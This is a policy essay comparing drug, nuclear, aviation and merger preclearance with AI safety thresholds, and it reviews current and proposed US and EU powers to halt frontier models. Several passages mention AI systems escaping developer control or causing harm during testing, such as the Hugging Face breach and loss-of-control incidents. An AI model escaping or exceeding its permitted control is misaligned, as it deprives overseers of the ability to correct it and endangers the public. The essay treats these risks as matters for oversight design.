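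According to the same critique, misuse is a fairly low-stakes problem for models that a company runs on its own computers, because small-scale abuse would probably be discovered first and the company could then withdraw the model. If so, a quick release with close monitoring is less reckless than it sounds. This partial defence of OpenAI is weaker if thieves take the weights, or if the model itself causes the harm during development.

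Both readings fit the public facts, and they are partly compatible, because a company can judge its own compliance and still work to meet the standard. The evidence supports the favourable reading on safeguards, since OpenAI named specific measures that followed the finding of 7 August. The evidence that the threshold delayed the release is much weaker, because nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out. The threshold might have delayed it by as much as four weeks, or by almost nothing if OpenAI had always planned to release it in early September.

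OpenAI probably has the records that would settle whether the threshold constrained it. The most useful would be Astra's release schedule as it stood before 6 August. If OpenAI then postponed the release, and cited the Critical finding in the messages ordering the delay, the threshold delayed the product. A dated draft of the Critical standard would show whether OpenAI wrote it before or after seeing how Astra's safeguards performed.

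The pass marks matter just as much. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. If the required refusal rate was 90% before testing began, 91.5% was a pass. If it was 95% and someone lowered it, or if nobody had set one, the safeguard could hardly have failed.

The framework also requires OpenAI to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasons. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. The documented reports and decisions would show whether the group asked for more time and whether leadership agreed. An outside reviewer with access to these records could probably answer the question in a few days, without learning anything about how to build the model.

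## How licensing and preclearance work, and whether they fit AI

A licensing law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to file its evidence and wait for an answer before releasing Astra, so a regulator would already have had the company's records. A preclearance law requires a company to submit one product or transaction for review before going ahead. American regulators have administered both kinds of law for decades, so there is far more evidence about how they work than about AI thresholds.

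### Four regimes

A company with a new drug tests it on animals and then on people, with the human trials usually run in three rounds. It then sends full reports of the studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell the drug until an approval takes effect. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree to a longer period. If the agency misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

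A nuclear reactor has traditionally needed one permission to be built and another to operate, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*. A newer procedure combines the two. The company behind two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, applied for a combined licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and opened the reactors in 2023 and 2024.

Before certifying a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with the manufacturer on which requirements the design must meet. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) shows how specific these are. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA writes special conditions for features the standard rules don't cover, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. The manufacturer then runs the tests and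 the FAA checks the results, often through the manufacturer's own employees.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait. The premerger section of the U.S. Code sets the wait at 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. Before the wait ends, either agency can demand more information and extend the wait for up to 30 days after the companies supply it (10 for a cash tender offer). After that, only a court can delay the deal.

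| | New drug | Nuclear reactor | New aircraft type | Large merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plan to sell it | Plan to build or run it | New design, or a major change to an old one | Value of the deal or size of the companies |
| Forbidden meanwhile | Sale | Construction, then operation | Commercial flight; test flights need a special certificate | Closing the deal |
| Burden of proof | Company | Company | Company | Government |
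| Who tests | Company; FDA reviews | Company; regulator reviews and inspects | Company; FAA or its delegates check | Agencies, using the companies' documents |
| Usual time | About 6 to 12 months after years of trials | Several years | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | 30 days; often many months after a demand for information |
| If the regulator says nothing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty for going ahead | Seizure, court orders, up to three years in prison | Daily fines, loss of licence, prison if wilful | Fines, loss of certificates, grounding | $10,000 a day in the statute, now over $50,000 with inflation |

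An outsider can check every trigger in the table, and none depends on whether the applicant thinks its product is dangerous. But if developers tested their own models against a capability threshold, and the law required them to apply for a licence after declaring it crossed, they would have the same reason to find no crossing that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. It would therefore be safer to trigger the review at a set level of computing or spending, and to use capability thresholds within the review to decide which safeguards the model needs.

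### What happens when the regulator says nothing

American drug law once allowed a company to sell a drug if the FDA did not object in time. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

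In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, thought the safety evidence was poor. Whenever the deadline for automatic approval approached, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Salvador counts 17 cases in the United States. If Kelsey had been ill or overworked, there would have been many more. Congress ended automatic approval that year and made companies prove that a drug works.

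A slow regulator burdens the public when a product is allowed unless the regulator objects by a deadline, and burdens companies and their customers when approval is required first. U.S. drug law now uses both rules. A company can start human trials 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency stops it, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

Astra gives an idea of what each default would mean for AI. If OpenAI had applied on 7 August, when it first announced that the model might be Critical, a 30-day wait would have ended on 6 September, three days after the model's release. A 180-day review would have ended on 3 February 2027. OpenAI was already testing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, by late September, so the longer review would have ended after the company had moved on to a newer model.

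Under merger law, the agencies may still challenge a merger after letting the waiting period run out, and a court can then order the company to sell what it bought. Similarly, in 1937, FDA staff could go round the country collecting the remaining bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Such later remedies fit AI badly, because if a developer publishes a model's weights and the model turns out to be dangerous, no court can get all the copies back.

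### The benefits and costs of drug approval

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 40 entirely new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many would have appeared without it, and he attributed nearly the whole fall to the law. He found little sign that drugs had become more effective, and estimated that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

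Other things changed in the 1960s too. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made companies more careful under any law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly halved research productivity, which is a large effect but much smaller than the total decline.

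Peltzman also counted a slight variation on an old pill as equal to a cure, and he probably underestimated the benefits. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 products that the FDA had cleared for safety between 1938 and 1962, and the agency eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for these ineffective products and perhaps going without something better.

Later research suggests that some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund more of them. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA target date were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. FDA staff disputed this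 finding, but it is a reason to be careful with short deadlines.

Peltzman's main point probably applies to AI as well. Nobody can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved, whereas the victims of a bad approval can be identified. Similarly, a model that a regulator holds back might have fixed software flaws before criminals found them. But a bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while an AI system that helped somebody start an epidemic would also hurt people who had never used it. The case for prior review is therefore stronger for the most dangerous AI than for most drugs.

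### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The FAA, then perhaps the most respected aviation regulator in the world, had certified both.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

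For decades the FAA had authorised manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that the pilots' manuals left it out as a result.

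This is a problem for any AI licence that relies mainly on the developer's own tests, as nearly all would have to for now. A certificate can even make things worse if others rely on it instead of making their own judgement, as airlines and foreign regulators did with the FAA's. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem wasn't fixed, but the agency let the planes keep flying with a warning to pilots.

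However, the FAA could also ground the MAX, and did so after the second crash, later than most other countries. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion. A company's own safety framework can't force a halt like that. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

Salvador argued in 2024 that aircraft certification was the best model for regulating AI, partly because only two people had died on American airlines since 2010. That figure left out the people killed in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, who were flying with foreign airlines, and in January 2025 a collision near Washington killed 67 people. Flying is still extremely safe, but certification is only one of the reasons.

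### What a licence would change in the AI race

A licensing requirement binds every developer in its jurisdiction, so a careful company no longer has to fear that domestic rivals will overtake it if it delays. The companies don't need to trust one another, provided they all expect the regulator to act.

The penalty for skipping preclearance must exceed what a developer gains by releasing early. In 2025 two senators proposed a law requiring developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal* (2025) reports a fine of $1 million a day for releasing without complying. If a two-month head start is worth $400 million, as in the earlier invented example, a developer could release at once, pay about $60 million in fines and still gain about $340 million. Merger law has had this problem on a smaller scale.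 FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance* describes a case from the 1990s in which the government accused two companies of deciding to skip the filing after weighing the likely fine against the cost of complying. An AI regulator would need the power to stop a release as well as to fine.

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, set out the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk work, and only if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought that requiring a licence to develop a model might be a useful addition to requiring one to deploy it widely.

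Salvador's scheme is more complete. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would need permission to start, and would have to predict how the model's abilities would grow. If the model did much better than predicted, the regulator could pause the run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would check them.

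### Where AI differs from drugs and aircraft

A licence required only for release would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Drugs and aircraft, by contrast, can do little harm before people use them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use powerful models internally to automate their research, with little outside oversight. Anderljung and colleagues add that a company may never plan to release a model.

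Development licences would cover these cases. As precedents, Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need special certificates, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs, which must register and accept inspections. But a development licence would be harder to enforce than a release licence, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a product. Salvador lists secret internal use as one of the five main problems with his scheme.

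AI tests are also much less mature than those for aircraft. Nobody has found a measure of safe behaviour equivalent to the 1.2% climb gradient used for aircraft. Suppose, for example, that 5 in 100 models are dangerous, and that a regulator relies on a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and let one dangerous model through.

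Still, a legal requirement can improve the science. Many drug companies did not run controlled trials until a 1962 law made them standard. A regulator can also write requirements for a single product when general rules don't exist yet, as with the special conditions for the A380. Salvador suggests starting with broad principles and making them more specific with experience. A weak test does less harm if failing it leads to more tests or limited release instead of a flat refusal.

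In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects government agencies to have trouble hiring enough people who understand AI systems, and few civil-service salaries can compete with those at OpenAI. But an AI regulator's caseload would be small, perhaps a few dozen models a year. For comparison, the nuclear regulator has more than 2,000 staff for fewer than 100 reactors. An AI regulator could also charge developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies.

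Foreign developers are the hardest problem for licensing. An American licensing requirement can keep a Chinese company's product out of the American market, but it can't stop the company from training the model or publishing the weights. Unless other governments adopt similar rules, licensing therefore shifts the competition from companies to countries. Voluntary thresholds have the same limitation, but a government is better placed than a company to negotiate with the Chinese government.

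### Entry, capture and futility

Neel Guha and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that licensing could protect large companies from competition and would need standards and expertise that governments lack. The history of drug regulation supports the worry about competition. In 1990, Thomas found that regulation had badly damaged research at small drug companies, while large ones lost some productivity but gained sales because they had fewer rivals. This is also a reason to be suspicious when a market leader asks for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023.

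A high threshold would reduce the problem. A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research can afford to file an application, and a university or start-up below the threshold wouldn't need to. Anderljung and colleagues, who share the concern, also propose subsidies for smaller applicants. But a high threshold doesn't help a start-up that is about to reach it, and the start-up's costs might jump just as it begins to threaten the leaders.

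Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, can happen without bribery. Staff who rely on a company for information, and may want to work there later, tend to adopt its point of view. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they join companies they have regulated, rotating staff between jobs and using independent experts. These measures would help, but aviation also had many rules, and they did not prevent capture. Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that a captured regulator still has powers that a later government can use. Under a voluntary system, the industry has control from the start.

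Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They argue that training gets cheaper every year, so people who ignore the rules will soon have the same abilities anyway. They add that restricting development to a few licensed companies would leave everybody relying on the same few models, with the same flaws. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks, for instance by fixing vulnerable software.

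They are probably right that a licence can't keep an ability rare for ever. But the first models with a new ability are expensive, and a delay before the ability spreads helps if defenders use it well. A licence could require every developer to stagger access to such abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. The argument for defences is also weaker for a model that escapes during training, since people outside the developer may not know that it exists.

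Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the senators' 2025 proposal "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. He has a point even if one trusts the current government, because a later one could refuse licences to companies it disliked. Clear criteria and quick access to a court reduce that danger but don't remove it.

### Free speech

A US licensing requirement would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write partly for each other to read, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They also expect courts to treat text a person produces with a model as that person's speech. Requiring a licence to release a model might then count as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it occurs.

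Courts permit licensing of speech if the law has clear standards, leads to prompt decisions, allows appeals to a judge and makes the government justify any refusal. Merger review comes closer to meeting these conditions than drug approval does. Courts could strike down a law that let an agency take a year to decide and made the developer prove that its model was safe.

Mark and Scher reply that a rule targeting a model's capabilities rather than the views it expresses may be content-neutral. Such a rule would face an easier legal test and would not need all four safeguards. Courts have upheld limits on software on similar grounds. In 2010 the Supreme Court also let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof of an imminent attack. Help with biological weapons looks like a good parallel to that case, but loss of control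 over an AI system looks like a weaker one. Neither author thinks free speech is the main obstacle. They worry more that agency rulemaking procedures are too slow for AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much stricter limits on AI.

### Designs between a promise and a licence

The Trump administration briefly considered a licence-like system in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how fast AI could find software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to FDA review, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The June order that followed only invited companies to give the government early access to their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had also failed, while milder ones that matched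 industry practice had passed. People who want outside control over AI developers soon may need something short of full licensing.

AI regulation could borrow from merger law. The developer would notify the government before a large training run or release and wait 30 days, and the government would need a court order to stop it for longer. Anthropic's draft bill contains part of this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Requiring a court order protects companies from arbitrary refusals. But an order is only useful before the weights are public, so the rule also needs a waiting period. The government would also have to prove a danger that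 even Anthropic's staff struggled to establish after months of work.

The government could also start with notification and add powers later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first report planned training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually seek approval for particular runs. A regulator would learn about the industry before it had to make hard decisions. But the later stages might never come, or might come only after a disaster, as happened with drug regulation in 1938 and 1962.

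Private assessors could make up for some of the staff shortage. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lorica warns that before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested products against independent standards for over a century. A regulator could also choose each company's assessor and collect the fee itself, so that strict assessors wouldn't lose clients.

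A licence requirement could be built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not perform a very large training run without a digital licence, which an authority could issue after an audit. The licence would expire, so the authority could stop a developer by not renewing it. If the authority did nothing, the training run could not go ahead, so enforcement would not rely on fines. The requirement would also bind foreign developers who used the same chips. It would not affect the many powerful chips already in use, and whoever controlled the digital keys could shut down a competitor or another country's AI industry.

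## What law now attaches to a crossed threshold

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American government requires a frontier developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. No legislature has listed dangerous abilities and specified what must happen when a model acquires one. Developers still decide both for themselves, but a public official can now punish them for ignoring those decisions.

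| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training past 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Training past 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also need revenue over $500 million a year | As in California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on new models and serious incidents | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
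| Who can compel | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, on the EU market | None in the statute | None in the statute |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

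These laws mostly apply based on computing power and revenue, so a developer can't avoid them by finding that its model fell just short of a dangerous capability.

### The European rules

The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

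The Act requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. A company that signs it agrees to define tiers of risk by what a model can do and to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It also agrees to continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable, an if-then commitment much like those in the companies' own frameworks. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to satisfy the Commission in some other way that it complies.

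A signatory may rewrite its framework if it records its reasons and gives the new version to the Commission's AI Office, but the rewrite does not change its duty under the Act. If a company loosened a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it, the Commission could still find that the company had failed to mitigate the risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. No American statute offers such a direct way to turn a voluntary AI safety promise into an obligation.

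According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. Their main weakness is geographical. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but a developer willing to give up its European customers could keep training the model in California and selling it everywhere else.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies which dangers developers must write about, but not where to put a threshold or what to do when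 a model crosses it.

The developer may also change its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a threshold, release the model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. SB 53 does not require the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended.

The law makes it harder to ignore a framework that is still in force. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Without SB 53, the dispute would have been only about a company's voluntary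 statements, but the attorney general could now ask a court to decide which interpretation was right. Even if the court sided with the Midas Project, OpenAI could reword the requirement for its next model.

New York nearly adopted a firmer rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes, and dropped the ban on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A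 statement of intent in the amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it doesn't forbid anything.

Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in the first half of 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires developers to submit to outside audits. CSIS reports that early versions of both those laws contained the same requirement, and that legislators removed it. An auditor can find out whether a developer followed its framework, which attorneys general would struggle to do by themselves. Audits therefore raise the chance of discovering a breach, even of a weak framework.

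### What the fines do to the decision to wait

The maximum fines are easier to judge beside the revenue of the companies that would pay them.

| Annual revenue | Time to earn California's $1 million maximum | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the minimum for California's main duties | 17.5 hours | About $15 million |
| $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual rate at the end of 2025 | 26 minutes | $600 million |
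| $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's revenue in 2025 | 80 seconds | $12 billion |

The maximum European fine is about 11 days' sales for any company large enough for the 3% rate to apply. The American maximums don't rise with company size, so they matter least to the companies most likely to cross a threshold first.

In the earlier invented example, a two-month head start was worth $400 million, and legal penalties had to add $200 million of expected cost to make the developer wait. In California, a single violation adds at most $1 million, even if enforcement is certain. A court might count more than one violation, but it would take about 200 to change the decision. In Europe, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, so a chance of just over one in three of paying the full amount would be enough to make it wait.

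The example may make the European rules look stronger than they are. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in over $3 billion every two months, so a two-month head start could easily be worth more than $400 million to it. The fine also applies only to breaches of the AI Act, so a developer that mitigated the risk adequately but broke a stricter promise of its own might owe nothing.

SB 53 probably has more effect through reputation than through its fines. A lawsuit by the attorney general would make internal documents public, and losing it would let critics say that the company had broken the law as well as its own commitments. The statute also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes a secret breach riskier. These effects could matter far more than a $1 million fine to a company that depends on the trust of its staff and customers, but they will be weakest for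 a developer with little reputation for safety to lose.

### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

A promise can also become legally enforceable without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a 1914 law that now forbids deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has used this rule for decades against companies that violated their published privacy policies. State attorneys general enforce similar laws.

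A developer might tell its customers that it never releases a model past a certain threshold until outside experts have approved the safeguards. If it then released one without asking any experts, the FTC could argue that it deceived the customers who relied on that statement, even if the developer had no obligation to make it.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so it instead obtains an order governing the company's future conduct. Breaking that order can bring penalties of over $50,000 per violation, which can add up daily. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of misleading users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. The payment was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, three times the maximum share for fines under the EU AI Act. But it came seven years after the order,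 and a new AI model may be obsolete within a year.

Whether the FTC could enforce a voluntary pledge depends heavily on wording, as the White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord alongside President Trump, and that it focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. If a signatory advertised that external auditors had checked its models when none had, that would be a fairly ordinary case of deception. If auditors found serious problems and the company released the model anyway, the FTC would have a much weaker case, unless the company had promised to act on their findings. The newest pledges, the Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles, could become enforceable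 in the same way if a company told its customers that it followed them.

The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over safety. An inquiry can force companies to hand over records, though it isn't a finding of wrongdoing. Those records could show whether a developer's tests and decisions matched its public account of them.

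Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to promise less. It also does little about promises that a company openly withdraws before breaking them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A warning threshold gives the FTC a weaker basis for a case than a promise to halt. But a company that advertised such a threshold and then concealed a crossing might be deceiving its customers, so the law could discourage companies from leaving crossings undeclared.

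### The June 2026 suspension

The clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model relied on export law. It involved Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had already alarmed officials, and a second model, Fable.

Trump's order on early access, signed on 2 June, lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days if the developer volunteers it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later, the government issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not an American citizen from using two Anthropic models, CSIS reports. Anthropic suspended access for everyone that day, possibly because an online service can't easily check every user's citizenship. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic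 restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

No published threshold led to this suspension. Neither Anthropic's policy nor any American law had a threshold for hacking. Nobody outside the government could have worked out beforehand which test result would lead to a directive, or what Anthropic had to do to have it lifted.

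The episode is good evidence that a government can halt access to a model very quickly. Anthropic attributed its 19 days without access to the export restrictions, so the cause is clear, unlike that of any delay to OpenAI's Astra. The episode is much weaker evidence that the halt made anyone safer, and the halt applied to one developer while its rivals carried on.

The case for this kind of discretion is that a list of thresholds drawn up a year earlier might have missed what made Mythos worrying, and a formal hearing could have taken longer than the whole suspension. But a company can't prepare for an unwritten rule. Officials who don't have to state a standard can also treat a disfavoured company more harshly than its rivals, and a court will find it hard to judge whether they applied their standard fairly. Dean Ball's warning about a federal veto over AI applies more strongly here than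 to the 2025 bill he was criticising, since that bill at least described the review.

### Proposed powers to stop a model

Several bills would give the government explicit power to stop a model. The main ones differ in what would happen if officials did nothing.

| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | The model goes ahead |
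| Anthropic's draft bill | A similar near-term risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident involving a model in use | Department of Homeland Security | The model stays in use |
| American AI Security Act | A compulsory review before release | National Security Agency reviews under Commerce Department rules | The developer may release it after the deadline |
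| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A general pause on advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The pause continues |

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and justify material changes within 30 days. It would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the Act becoming law. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed outside assessor to judge whether their framework was adequate and whether they followed it. No American law in force has both minimum requirements for frameworks and outside assessment of their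 adequacy.

The bill measures adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage and was certain to bring $1 billion in benefits. Its expected damage would be $500 million, so it would pass on a simple calculation, even if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers and the damage fell on other people.

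The power to stop a model is separate from all this. The commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined by the same limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The order would work in two steps:

1. **Provisional order:** The secretary makes a preliminary finding and normally gives the developer a chance to fix the problem first. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, in which the secretary has to justify the order.
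2. **Final order:** The secretary makes a full written finding. The order lasts 90 days and the secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding each time.

A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Officials could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. A developer that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day. Over sixty days, that would be $600 million, more than the $400 million gain in the invented example. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The fines for breaking the framework rules are lower, at $1 million a day.

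Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide first. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The News International notes that the limits are high and that Anthropic, which wrote the bill, is one of the companies it would regulate. Baker Botts adds that none of the incidents developers had recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

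The last point matters less than it seems, because both texts cover what a model might do, and a court needn't wait for 50 casualties. The limits are still poorly suited to a power to stop models. SB 53 uses the same figures to define which dangers a company must describe, and a demanding definition does little harm there. Under the bills, officials would have to show that a disaster of that size was imminent, which Anthropic's own experience suggests they often couldn't.

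*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the FRONTIER Act, finds a similar gap between what officials would learn and what they could act on. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. The secretary could suspend the model only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent. The Hugging Face breach would probably have led only to a report.

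The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for noncompliance. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the event that prompted it.

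The American AI Security Act comes closest to preclearance. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review it, or 60 with an extension. Developers could generally release a model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as companies can under merger law.

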